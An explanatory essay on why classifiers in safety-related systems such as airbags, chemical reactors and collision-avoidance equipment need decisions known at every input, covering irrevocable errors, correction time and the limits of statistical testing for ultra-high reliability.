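# Why safety-related systems need classifiers whose decision is known at every input

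## What does it mean for a classifier's decision to be determined at every input?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts messages into "spam" and "not spam", and the control unit of an airbag sorts sensor readings into "fire" and "do not fire". Engineers can write such a function by hand as a list of rules, or use a learning algorithm to fit one to recorded examples. They can easily check what a learned classifier does on those examples, but it is much harder to find out what it will do on an input that resembles none of them.

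That gap does little harm in a spam filter. Between 2006 and 2009, a group at Siemens and the University of Magdeburg argued that it is too dangerous in safety-related systems, where a learned classifier needs "well-defined" behaviour. They meant that people can determine the classifier's decision exactly at every possible input, including inputs for which no data exist.

Nusser, Otte and Hauptmann (2008), in *Interpretable Ensembles of Local Models for Safety-Related Applications*, call a system safety-related if its malfunction or failure may kill or seriously injure people, destroy or badly damage equipment, or harm the environment. Their examples are aviation, cars, medical systems and process control. Safety engineers tend to define the term by the system's function instead. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines such a system in its glossary entry *Safety-Related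 System* as one that implements the safety functions that bring equipment to a safe state or keep it there. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide to an international standard for electronic safety systems, describes the purpose of those functions as keeping risks at an accepted level. The first definition is wider because it includes any component whose failure can do serious harm, even if it wasn't installed for protection.

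### A reactor with two sensors

Suppose a classifier has to choose between "keep running" and "shut down" for a chemical reactor, based on a thermometer that reads from 0 to 300 °C and a pressure gauge that reads from 0 to 20 bar. The input space is the set of all combinations of values the classifier could receive, including those that never occur in the data. Here it is a rectangle 300 degrees wide and 20 bar high.

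The algorithm learns from training data, which are recorded examples labelled with their class. Suppose a few hundred readings come from normal operation, all between 100 and 180 °C and between 2 and 8 bar, and are labelled "keep running". A few dozen more come from past upsets, between 200 and 230 °C and between 10 and 13 bar, and are labelled "shut down". These two patches cover 9.5% of the rectangle, and the rest contains no data.

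Suppose one candidate classifier, Rule A, shuts the reactor down above 190 °C, and another, Rule B, shuts it down above 9 bar. A classifier's decision boundary is the surface in the input space where its output changes from one class to another; with two inputs, it is a line. Both rules have a boundary that runs between the patches, so both classify every training example correctly. At 40 °C and 15 bar (perhaps a cold vessel with a blocked outlet), Rule A keeps the reactor running and Rule B shuts it down. At 250 °C and 3 bar, Rule A shuts it down and Rule B keeps it running. The engineers cannot determine which rule to prefer by testing them on the recorded data.

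Interpolation is a model's behaviour at new inputs between the training points, and extrapolation is its behaviour at inputs beyond them. A reading of 150 °C and 5 bar requires interpolation. So does 185 °C and 9.5 bar, which lies in the gap between the patches, and the two rules disagree even there. The cold vessel at 15 bar requires extrapolation. In *Safe and Interpretable Machine Learning*, Otte (2013) attributes bad extrapolation to running the model in a range where the training data do not specify what it should do. The data specify the desired output at several hundred points, and the form of the model determines its output everywhere else.

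### Where the demand comes from

Going by the group's own citations, the series starts with *Machine learning methods for safety-related domains*, a review by Clemens Otte, Sebastian Nusser and Werner Hauptmann in the proceedings of a 2006 symposium on fuzzy systems in Magdeburg. The three then set out their argument in *Learning Binary Classifiers for Applications in Safety-Related Domains*, which appeared in *Proceedings 17. Workshop Computational Intelligence*, edited by Mikut and Reischl (2007). They repeated it almost word for word in their 2008 paper for ESANN, a European symposium on neural networks.

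Rudolf Kruse, a professor at Magdeburg, was involved in three later texts. He co-wrote *Maschinelles Lernen von validierbaren Klassifikatoren zur autonomen Steuerung sicherheitsrelevanter Systeme* (Nusser, Otte and colleagues, 2009), which appeared in a German automation journal. He was also an examiner of Nusser's doctoral thesis at Magdeburg, *Robust Learning in Safety-Related Domains* (2009), and is the fourth author of a book chapter by Nusser, Otte and colleagues, *Learning Verifiable Ensembles for Classification Problems with High Safety Requirements*.

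The group's practical interest was the control of airbags and belt pretensioners. In the book chapter, Nusser and colleagues explain that such classifiers are learned from data because experts often know the domain too imperfectly to supply a purely analytical solution, and because learning saves development time and cost. They also report that the experts distrust the learned models, because the models are hard to verify and nobody can say exactly how they interpolate and extrapolate. Requiring well-defined behaviour is an attempt to address that distrust while still learning from data.

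### The argument, premise by premise

The 2007 and 2008 papers both run through the argument in a single paragraph. With numbers added, and with each step spelled out a little, it goes like this:

1. In a safety-related application, nobody can rectify a wrong decision.
2. The available training data are often too sparse.
3. The inputs are too many, and most problems need a model that uses many of them at once.
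4. Because data are sparse and inputs are many, engineers often cannot adequately apply statistical risk estimation, which would put a trustworthy number on how often the classifier will err.
5. Models with many inputs are hard to verify, may overfit (they match accidents of the training data instead of the pattern behind them), and often interpolate and extrapolate in ways that people cannot see through.
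6. Therefore the method that builds the model must give it well-defined interpolation and extrapolation.

The paper gives the example of a support vector machine, a common kind of learned classifier, whose decision flips in a region without any data.

The argument depends heavily on wrong decisions being irreversible. A spam filter also faces sparse data and a great many inputs, but nobody asks to know its decision on every possible message, because the user can recover a lost message from the spam folder. The argument also depends on the claims about data. If the reactor had a million records that represented its future operation well, an engineer could estimate how often the classifier fails and compare that rate with the accepted level of risk. A wrong decision would still be irreversible, but the case for inspecting every input would be weaker.

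The shortage of data gets worse as the number of inputs grows. If the range of each of the two reactor sensors is divided into ten steps, the input space has 100 cells, and a few hundred well-placed records could put several in each. Otte later described a data set from car crash tests with 52 features, which would give 10^52 cells at ten steps per feature. This count somewhat overstates the problem, because real inputs depend on one another and most of the cells will never occur. But some inputs will fall in cells that have no records, and the data don't show which cells those will be.

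The premise is that data are "often" too sparse, but the conclusion states the requirement without that qualification. Strictly, the argument supports the requirement only for applications where statistics do fall short, and somebody would have to show this case by case.

The argument that a model must be well-defined everywhere because people cannot see through it also rests on some assumptions that the 2008 paper leaves unstated. One is that the system will meet inputs far from the data. This seems reasonable, because a broken thermometer can send 0 °C while the reactor is hot. Another is that nothing else in the system would catch a wrong decision. Whether that is true depends on the design of the particular plant or car.

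The most doubtful assumption seems to be that people who see a decision can tell whether it is right. The group chose to learn from data because expert knowledge is imperfect, yet they want experts to validate the result against that same knowledge. A reasonable reply, which the group does not spell out, is that recognising a bad decision can be much easier than writing a rule that avoids all of them. An engineer who could not draw the reactor's boundary from scratch may see immediately that a cold vessel at 15 bar must not go on running. How well this holds for less familiar combinations of inputs is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between domains.

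### "Decision bounds", "decisions" and "always correct"

Nusser and colleagues explained the demand in a footnote to their 2007 workshop paper, where "well-defined" means that people can exactly determine the "decision bounds" of the learned models for every point of the input space. In the matching 2008 footnote, they replaced "decision bounds" with "decisions".

Read literally, the older wording is stronger. Anyone who knows exactly where the boundary runs, and which class lies on each side, knows the decision everywhere. Being able to determine the decision at every point may mean only that someone can compute it for any given point. An engineer can do that for a million points and still miss a bulge in the boundary that falls between two of them.

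For digital sensors this difference disappears in principle, because they have finitely many readings. If each of the reactor's two sensors reports 4,096 levels, the input space has about 16.8 million points, and a computer can check them all. With 52 such inputs, the number of points has 188 digits, which is too many for any computer to check. The text around the footnote hardly changed, so the rewording was very likely meant only to tidy up the phrase (individual points don't have boundaries). Still, a reader who takes both footnotes literally will find two different requirements.

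In the book chapter, Nusser and colleagues go much further. They want a guarantee that the interpolation and extrapolation behaviour "is always correct", along with strong evidence that the solution is valid in the whole input space and satisfies all functional specifications. A specification states precisely which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. In his thesis, Nusser also calls it imperative to guarantee that the learned solution is correct, and in 2013 Otte asks for a model that is correct for all possible inputs if its errors could be fatal.

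Everyone can determine that Rule A keeps the cold vessel running at 15 bar, so it satisfies both footnotes. It fails the book chapter's demand because that decision is bad. "Always correct" is also stricter than the aim in *Functional safety and IEC 61508*, where an accepted level of risk allows some failures.

The 2008 paper already contains the beginnings of the later demand. It refers to "unintended" extrapolation, and behaviour can only be unintended if someone has an idea of what it should be.

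### Repeatable, known in advance, correct

A more basic problem with the 2008 footnote is that every deterministic program satisfies it. Such a program returns one decision for each input, and anyone who has the program can find that decision exactly by running it. This includes the support vector machine, the paper's cautionary example. Once trained, it is a fixed formula, and its decision is as determinate in the empty region as in the middle of the data.

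The group's own remedy makes the point sharper. They combine several small classifiers, each of which uses only two or three of the inputs, so that experts can look at a picture of each one. In the published examples these small classifiers are themselves support vector machines, so the kind of formula is the same in the warning and in the cure. What changes is whether a person can survey the whole of it before the system goes into use. The demand therefore has to concern what people know about the classifier, and it helps to keep three properties of a decision apart:

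- A decision is repeatable if the same input always gives it.
- It is known in advance if people established it before deployment.
- It is correct if it is the right one, which in practice means that the specification accepts it.

In this example, the reactor must, under its specification, shut down above 200 °C or above 10 bar and keep running inside the normal patch. Elsewhere, either decision is acceptable. A new rule, Rule C, shuts the reactor down above 190 °C or above 9 bar. With Rule C included, five possible classifiers compare as follows at 40 °C and 15 bar.

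| Classifier | Decision at 40 °C, 15 bar | Repeatable | Known in advance | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that draws a random number | Varies | No | No | Only by chance |
| A neural network that nobody has examined there | Keep running | Yes | No | No |
| Another unexamined network | Shut down | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rule A | Keep running | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rule C | Shut down | Yes | Yes | Yes |

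The unexamined networks always give the same decision for the same input, but no one knows in advance what that decision will be. Rule A's decision is known in advance but incorrect. One of the networks gets the decision right, but its makers would have no grounds for relying on it.

Repeatability is the easiest of the three to achieve, though software does not always have it. A program that stores earlier readings can give different outputs for the same temperature and pressure. The usual fix is to count the stored readings as part of the input, which restores repeatability but makes the input space larger.

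A repeatable decision can be wrong every time. The ILO Encyclopaedia article on safety-related control systems separates random hardware failures, such as those caused by wear, from systematic faults. Systematic faults include specification or design errors that make a system fail at a particular combination of inputs. Rule A has such a fault and will fail in the same way whenever the cold vessel reaches 15 bar.

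A classifier's decision can be known in advance without listing every input. For example, a proof that a classifier never outputs "keep running" at pressures above 10 bar establishes its decision for all those inputs, with no need to check them one by one. For many purposes, a few general statements like this are enough, even without knowing the exact decision boundary.

Correctness depends on the specification, which can permit a dangerous decision. The specification above allows either decision at 0 °C and 5 bar. If that reading comes from a broken thermometer and the reactor is actually at 250 °C, "keep running" satisfies the specification but may destroy the vessel. Requiring correct decisions in the complete input space therefore also requires the people who write the specification to consider readings that no working sensor would send.

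In the Siemens argument, the fact that nobody can undo a wrong decision is a reason to want correct decisions. The footnotes ask for decisions that people can know in advance, which is valuable mainly because it gives them a chance to find the wrong ones in time. In his thesis, Nusser moves from known decisions to correct ones when he concludes that correctness "can therefore be guaranteed" because experts can interpret the small classifiers. But inspection only makes the decisions known. They become correct only if the experts look everywhere, recognise each error and have some way to remove it. For the made-up data set in their 2008 paper, Nusser and colleagues print the boundary of each small classifier, and the combined model still misclassifies four of the 250 training points. They knowingly accepted those errors in order to make none in the class they most wanted to protect.

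## When can a wrong decision not be put right?

The Siemens argument starts from the premise that nobody can correct a wrong decision. The group's main application, the airbag, fits this premise very well. Nusser and colleagues point out that an airbag system can fire only once, and that in a frontal crash it has to do so within 15 to 30 milliseconds. No driver can react in that time, so nobody can intervene before the decision takes effect.

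Both kinds of error can injure people. If the control unit doesn't fire the airbag in a severe crash, the occupants lose its protection, and if it fires late they can still suffer severe injuries. If it fires needlessly, the bag inflates at great speed towards people who might have been unhurt. In 1996 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, called the resulting conflict a "serious dilemma". It estimated that airbags had saved 1,664 lives, 164 of them passengers. By November of that year it had also identified 31 crashes in which the passenger airbag fatally injured a child.

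"Fire" is irrevocable, meaning that nobody can reverse it or compensate for it before harm occurs. The control unit can revise "do not fire" a moment later, until the time window closes. This makes wrong firing the harder error to keep rare, since a single wrong "fire" sets off the bag. Suppose a control unit decides every millisecond during 5,000 hours of driving. It makes 18 billion decisions, so even one wrong "fire" per billion would give the average car 18 false firings. An error rate therefore means little unless we know whether it is per millisecond, per journey or per crash.

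The two errors can also differ in how much harm they do. Let q be the probability that the occupants need the bag, M the harm from failing to fire, and F the harm from firing without need. Firing has the lower expected harm when (1 − q)F < qM, or equivalently when q > F/(F + M). The unit should therefore fire once q exceeds 10% if failing to fire is nine times as harmful as firing without need, and once q exceeds 50% if the two are equally harmful. In the 2007 paper in Mikut and Reischl, the Siemens group proposed one method for problems where the errors are equally harmful and another for problems where they are not. The second method does not allow any submodel to misclassify a "preferred class" during training.

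### How much a lost chance of correction costs

A simple formula gives the expected loss per decision when some errors can be corrected:

L = p[(1 − r)H + rh]

Here p is the probability that the decision is wrong, and r is the probability that someone or something corrects a wrong decision in time. H is the harm if a wrong decision goes uncorrected, and h is the smaller harm that remains after a correction.

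Suppose that the probability of a wrong decision, p, is 0.001, and that a wrong decision does 1,000 units of harm if it is not corrected (H) and 1 unit if it is (h). With a 99% chance of correction, the expected loss is 0.001 × (0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1), or about 0.011. With no chance of correction, it is 0.001 × 1,000, or 1. To reduce that loss to 0.011, the designers would have to make errors about 91 times rarer.

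| Chance of correction, r | Expected loss at p = 0.001 | Error rate that gives a loss of 0.011 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 1 in 91 |
| 0.99 | 0.011 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.101 | 1 in 9,200 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 in 45,500 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 91,000 |

The expected loss is most sensitive to r when r is close to 1. At r = 0.99, the 1% of errors that nobody corrects account for 91% of the expected loss. A team that believes r is 0.99 when it is 0.9 underestimates the loss by a factor of about nine. That is almost as large as the factor by which the loss grows when r falls from 0.9 to 0.

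The formula also shows that irrevocability alone is little reason for concern. If H were 2 and h were 1, losing every chance of correction could at most double the loss. For example, a letter cannot be unsent, but most letters sent by mistake do little damage. The factor in the example is large because r is low and H is much greater than h.

### Time, a safe state and someone who notices

The chance of correcting a wrong decision depends first on how much time there is before it causes harm. Car engineers call this time the fault tolerant time interval, which is the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024, *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*). The car's safety mechanisms have to detect the fault and react to it within that interval.

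The start of the interval is easy to record, but engineers judge its end subjectively, according to Jones and colleagues. They propose calculating a hazard score between 0 and 100 from distances, speeds, visibility and similar factors, and ending the interval when the score passes a chosen threshold. This would make the judgement more consistent but wouldn't remove it, because someone would still have to choose the threshold beforehand.

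The matching term in the process industry is process safety time. EEMUA's glossary entry *Process Safety Time* defines it as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function doesn't act. A note adds that the safety system should be fast enough even under worst-case conditions. Only part of this time is available for a correction. In the trade magazine PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a table separates the time from the first upset to the trip point, where the automatic shutdown starts, from the time between the trip point and the design limit. The shutdown has to take effect within the second period.

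Suppose that the reactor from the previous section should start shutting down at 10 bar and that its vessel is designed for 18 bar. If the classifier wrongly decides to keep the reactor running, the operators have eight minutes to overrule it when the pressure rises by 1 bar per minute, but only two seconds when it rises by 4 bar per second. The time available can differ this much even when the classifier, the input and the wrong decision are the same.

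In some systems there is no time to correct a wrong decision. IADC's *Maintenance Plan*, a lexicon page of the drilling contractors' association, contains an ISO definition of safety systems that work in "continuous mode", where the hazardous event occurs as soon as the safety system fails. Systems in "demand mode" are mostly on standby, so if one fails while nothing is wrong with the plant, a technician may be able to repair it before it is needed.

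Time to correct a wrong decision is of little use unless the system has a safe state, a condition in which the hazard is absent or tolerable. According to the Analog Devices blog post *The Importance of Time*, reaching a safe state with a large spinning motor usually means stopping it, unless the motor is on a flying aeroplane. Once a plant has stopped, engineers can take hours to work out what went wrong, but an aircraft with a fault has to keep flying while the crew deals with it.

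Finally, somebody or something has to notice the error and respond correctly, and designers can easily overestimate how often this will happen. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigation agency NTSB, describes a clear case. MCAS, an automatic function on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Boeing rated unintended activation as a "major" hazard, less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it in time.

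Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement, but not the false sensor reading that caused it, so the test pilots didn't face the other alerts such a reading sets off, including a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude. In October 2018 a Lion Air crew faced all of them together. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew countered each push, but only partly for the last few. All 189 people on board died, and 157 more died in an Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same sensor fault, switched off the electric trim and landed safely.

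The lesson about r from MCAS also applies to learned classifiers, although MCAS was not one. Each wrong command was reversible, and pilots reversed most of them. But if a crew had an independent 99% chance of countering each of 20 commands, they would counter all 20 only 82% of the time. The three flights can't give a value for r, because they are too few and two of them are known only because they crashed. They do show that a value can be badly wrong when designers assume it and test it only under simplified conditions.

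### Decisions from four sectors

The table places decisions from the Siemens group's four example sectors on the scale of r. The entries are rough judgements because circumstances differ from case to case.

| Sector | Wrong decision | Time for correction | Chance of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Fire the airbag | None | Zero |
| Cars | Brake hard on a motorway | A few seconds | Depends on the traffic behind |
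| Cars | Display the wrong speed limit | Until the driver relies on it | High |
| Medicine | Inject too much of a drug | Seconds to hours | Depends on the drug and the staff |
| Medicine | Mark a scan as clear | Often weeks | High if a radiologist reads it again |
| Aviation | Advise the pilot to climb | 15 to 35 seconds | Depends on the altitude |
| Aviation | Draw attention to a harmless aircraft | Until the pilot has looked | High |
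| Process plant | Keep running during an upset | Seconds to hours | Depends on how fast the upset develops |
| Process plant | Flag a healthy pump for repair | Until a technician checks it | Close to 1 |

The aviation entries refer to TCAS II, a system that warns pilots of collisions. Its designers wrote its rules by hand, but its decisions are of the kind that worried the Siemens group. According to a booklet from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, TCAS II divides the distance to another aircraft by the closing speed to estimate the time to the closest approach. When this time falls below a threshold of 15 to 35 seconds, depending on altitude, and the vertical separation is also too small, the system recommends a climb, a descent or a limit on vertical speed. It then keeps monitoring and can strengthen or reverse its advice.

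Whether a reversal helps depends on how much time remains before the closest approach. The FAA expects pilots to start responding within five seconds of the first advisory and within 2.5 seconds of a later one. Suppose TCAS wrongly advises an aircraft in level flight to climb and reverses the advisory ten seconds later, and the pilot follows both instructions at the standard rates. If the first advisory comes 35 seconds before the closest approach, the aircraft ends up nearly 600 feet below its original altitude, so the correction has worked. If it comes 15 seconds before, the aircraft is about 175 feet above its original altitude at the closest approach and has only just stopped climbing.

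A reversal also works only if the pilot follows it. The FAA notes that pilots manoeuvred against the advice on their displays in a near miss over Japan in 2001 and in the mid-air collision over Überlingen in 2002. Yet TCAS's overall record is a reason not to treat every possible error as disqualifying. The FAA found in its safety study that TCAS will cause some critical near-collisions, but that the total number with TCAS is less than a tenth of what it would have been without it.

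The same equipment also makes decisions that are easy to put right. Before it recommends a manoeuvre, it usually issues a traffic advisory, which helps the pilot look for the other aircraft. In training slides, the FAA tells pilots not to manoeuvre in response to one. A false traffic advisory takes up some of the pilot's attention, but too many might teach crews to take the system less seriously.

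It is harder to say whether a wrong decision in emergency braking can be put right. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, describe a system that overrides the driver when there may be no time for a human to control the situation, and they note that braking wrongly can cause severe harm. But they also want each intervention to bring the car to a safe and controllable state, from which the driver can perhaps take over again.

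Suppose a car on a motorway brakes at 8 metres per second squared for one second because of a false detection, then releases the brakes. It has lost about 29 km/h. On an empty road, the driver is frightened but can accelerate again. If another car is following 20 metres behind at the same initial speed and its driver doesn't react, the two collide about three seconds after the braking began. Releasing the brakes doesn't prevent this collision, because the first car is still moving more slowly than the one behind it.

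Once a pump has injected a drug, nobody can take it back out of the patient, but staff can stop a slow infusion early, and some drugs, including opioids, have antidotes. Nobody can remove absorbed radiation either. However, clinics usually spread radiotherapy over many sessions, so staff who notice an excessive dose after the first session can reduce the later ones. This only partly compensates for the error, and it is not possible when the patient receives a single large dose.

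A wrong reading of a scan does not by itself harm the patient. The image stays on file, and a second radiologist can read it again the next day. If nobody does, a missed tumour may grow until treatment no longer works, and the decision becomes irrevocable. Correcting the reading depends on the second radiologist, so a hospital that bought the classifier to save on second readings would lower r.

If an emergency shutdown system stops a process plant needlessly, the plant usually loses production and has to restart, which is expensive but recoverable. If the system fails to stop the plant when it should, the vessel can be destroyed. A designer who is unsure can therefore often choose to stop the reactor, but has no equally harmless choice for an airbag, whose deployment cannot be undone.

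### Does the premise hold for whole sectors?

In 2007 the Siemens group described safety-related problems as "an application domain where a wrong decision cannot be rectified". Taken literally, this is false. People routinely correct decisions in all four of the group's sectors, and some of the most dangerous decisions there can be corrected within a few seconds or minutes. In the later book chapter, Nusser and colleagues write only that it is "often" impossible to rectify a wrong decision. They also say that their method suits applications ranging from decision support and plant monitoring to control tasks with very high safety requirements. Someone who receives advice from a decision support system can usually reject it, so the group's own list extends well beyond irrevocable decisions.

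It may be fairer to read the 2007 sentence as a loose description of the airbag, the application at hand. Still, the difference matters to anyone applying the argument elsewhere. A hospital can't conclude that its scan classifier needs well-defined behaviour at every input just because the classifier is a medical system.

Whether a wrong decision can be corrected depends on the circumstances as well as the type of decision. A wrong climb advisory can be corrected at some altitudes but not at others, and wrong braking is harmless unless another car is behind. According to *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511*, a summary by the consultancy Primatech, the process industry's standard for safety systems similarly notes that a hazardous event causes harm only if people, property or the environment are exposed to it, and that harm to people also depends on whether they can escape. The same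 gas release can be fatal in a crowded hall but harmless on a fenced-off site.

Whether a wrong decision is irrevocable therefore depends on both the decision and the situation in which it is made. Establishing this means going through the situations in which the classifier could make that decision and estimating the time left to correct it, the available safe states and the chance that anyone will notice the error. This takes a few lines for the airbag, but for emergency braking it requires assumptions about traffic, and the result will be a range of values for r.

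### What follows if a decision is irrevocable

When r is zero, the formula becomes L = pH. Correction after the decision no longer helps, so designers have to prevent errors or make them less harmful. Airbags allow some of both. Nusser and colleagues describe a front airbag with two stages, the first of which inflates it to 70%. Firing only the first stage by mistake presumably does less damage than inflating the airbag fully, so the two-stage design lowers H without changing how often the classifier errs. Designers can sometimes also raise r by adding a fallback or acting earlier, and the decision is then no longer irrevocable.

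The formula has no term for whether anyone knew the decision in advance. Suppose experts have inspected one airbag classifier at every input and know it will decide wrongly in one crash in 1,000, in a region they could not repair. Nobody has inspected a second classifier, but it decides wrongly in only one crash in 91,000. If each error does the same harm, the second classifier does far less damage. The fact that a wrong decision cannot be undone is a reason to want a lower error rate, and knowing every decision in advance is one possible way to achieve that.

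A serious objection is that nobody would know the second classifier's error rate. This objection rests on the shortage of data, which is a separate premise of the Siemens argument. The shortage matters more when a decision cannot be put right, because the error rate must then be much lower, and showing that it is requires much stronger evidence.

When a wrong decision can't be put right, learning from errors in use also does more harm. The makers of a spam filter can release it and correct the errors that users report, each of which does harm h. With an airbag, every error found on the road has already done harm H. The makers therefore need to find as many errors as they can before the first car leaves the factory. Inspecting the classifier's decisions at inputs without data is a sensible part of that search, particularly where a wrong decision would do the most harm. But this reason for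 inspection gets weaker as H gets smaller, and it doesn't apply to inputs where either decision would be acceptable.

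## Why is a good test record often not enough?

If an irrevocable decision requires a very low error rate, the classifier's makers have to show that they have achieved it. They can test the classifier and count its mistakes, but simple statistics show that this takes many tests.

### What a run of tests without failure proves

Suppose a classifier passes n independent tests, which the testers draw at random from the situations it will meet in use. If it fails each test with probability p, the chance that it passes all n is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

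(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n unless n is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is about 1% after 300 such tests and 0.1% after 3,000. A single failure raises it to about 4.7/n.

The 95% means that a classifier with p above 3/n would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such test runs. It is not the probability that p is below 3/n. The true p may be far lower than 3/n, or even zero, but the tests alone can't show that.

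In the 2007 paper in Mikut and Reischl, the Siemens group describes an airbag data set of about 40,000 points with 30 inputs each. If these were 40,000 independent tests, a record with no errors would give a limit of 0.0075% on the error rate. However, the points come from only 40 time series, each representing one standardised crash test situation. Each series has about 1,000 points on average, and a classifier that gets one of them right will probably get the next one right too. The number of independent tests is therefore closer to 40, which gives a limit of 7.2%.

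Even the 7.2% limit on the error rate is generous. The group's best model made the right decision for all 40 series, but the algorithm had apparently also learned from them, so the result was not an independent test. Supporting that limit would take 40 new series without an error. If the airbag should fire in only 20 of them, the limit on the rate of missed firings would be 14%. To support the earlier example's rate of one error in 91,000 crashes, the makers would need about 273,000 crash tests without an error.

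### Three billion hours

For systems that work continuously, engineers usually state the required failure rate per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of T hours without one is e^(−λT), so after T hours without failure the 95% upper limit on λ is about 3/T. Showing that the rate is at most 10^-9 per hour therefore takes about 3 billion hours without failure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit.

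Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a limit of 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour for civil airliners as probably the most frequently quoted requirement of this kind. Even at that rate, they point out, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

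In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) worked through a requirement ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10^-9 in a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With ten copies, usually the most a budget allows, they would wait 114,000 years, and even with 10,000 copies, 114 years.

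Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone with no prior opinion about the failure rate should expect after t₀ hours without failure. In their model, the probability of at least t further hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 99% chance of another 10 hours but only a 50% chance of another 1,000. For the NASA requirement, this formula also gives 10 billion hours of testing.

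Someone who already has good reason to trust the system needs less testing, but most of their final confidence then comes from that initial trust. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but is prepared to test for only 1,000 hours essentially has to believe in the million hours from the start.

### Finding and fixing faults

Teams fix each fault they find during testing, and they can use the trend in the failure rate to predict how reliable the system will become. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. They extended the trend to the failure probability that a system with ten inputs per second would need. Reaching it would take 23 fixes, and testers would need about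 340,000 years to find the last of those bugs. For the other programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to find.

Fixing faults found in testing improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini studied, the total testing time increased almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated mean time to the next failure increased less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Retraining a learned classifier is probably more likely to do this than correcting a line of code, because retraining can change the decision boundary at inputs far from the error that prompted it.

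Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely make decisions. If a system makes only one decision a month and testers can try ten per second, the expected test time falls from 1.14 million years to 16 days. They set such systems aside because these are not usually real-time. But computers have become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*), looking back after 20 years, agreed that very extensive simulated testing had become feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation and the program that judges the answers are trustworthy.

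That doubt seems especially relevant to learned classifiers. A classifier that takes a microsecond per decision can process 3 billion inputs in 50 minutes, but someone has to supply 3 billion realistic crashes, each labeled with the right decision. A crash simulator can generate them, though the measured error rate will be only as credible as the simulator's model of how cars deform.

Combining several classifiers helps less than it would if their failures were independent. If two classifiers each failed independently on one input in 10,000, both would fail on only one in 100 million. According to Littlewood and Strigini, experiments with separately written programs have shown much smaller gains, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version. Classifiers that learn from the same 40 crash series will presumably share many gaps.

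None of this implies a fixed numerical limit on what tests can show. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that the feasible claim depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. They complained that other authors had attributed fixed limits to them, often failure probabilities of 10^-4 or 10^-5 per demand. IEC 61508 takes a similar position. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, it recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that this can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

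### How many miles for a driverless car?

Driverless cars have a much easier target than airliners, because the natural comparison is with human drivers, who fail far more often. Even so, the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) found that test drives alone could not show whether the cars meet that target before they go on sale. It used the 2013 US rates for human drivers, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

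| What the drives should show, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries | Miles for reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, given no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

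The first row uses the same formula as the airbag example. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. The second row requires many more miles because estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths. The mileages in the third row are large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The same fleet would need about 500 years to drive the third-row mileage for deaths.

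The number of miles needed depends heavily on how much safer the car is than a human driver. Showing that its death rate is 5% below the human rate would take 215 billion miles. For a 50% reduction, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 1.1 billion miles for deaths and 16 million for injuries. A large improvement in a common outcome is therefore fairly easy to demonstrate.

A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that such calculations ignore everything about a car except its accident-free mileage. The contributor argues that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, so the realistic question is how much driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. This seems to me an accurate description of how engineers reason, but the difficulty is then to justify the initial confidence. The contributor also thinks the simple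 calculation is useful, because people still claim great safety on seriously inadequate evidence.

### How little of the input space the data touch

A classifier's failure rate in use doesn't measure coverage, which is how much of the input space the data have reached. Dividing the range of each of the 30 inputs in the airbag data into ten intervals gives 10^30 cells. The 40,000 data points can touch at most 40,000 of them, or 4 in 10^26. Even with only two intervals per input, "low" and "high", there are about a billion cells, and the data touch at most 0.004% of them.

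This is one part of what statisticians call the curse of dimensionality. Another is that examples get farther apart as the number of input variables grows. Suppose the data are spread evenly and an engineer draws a box around a new case to capture 1% of them. With two input variables, the box must span 10% of each variable's range. With 30, it must span 86%, so the "similar" examples inside it can differ from the new case in almost every respect.

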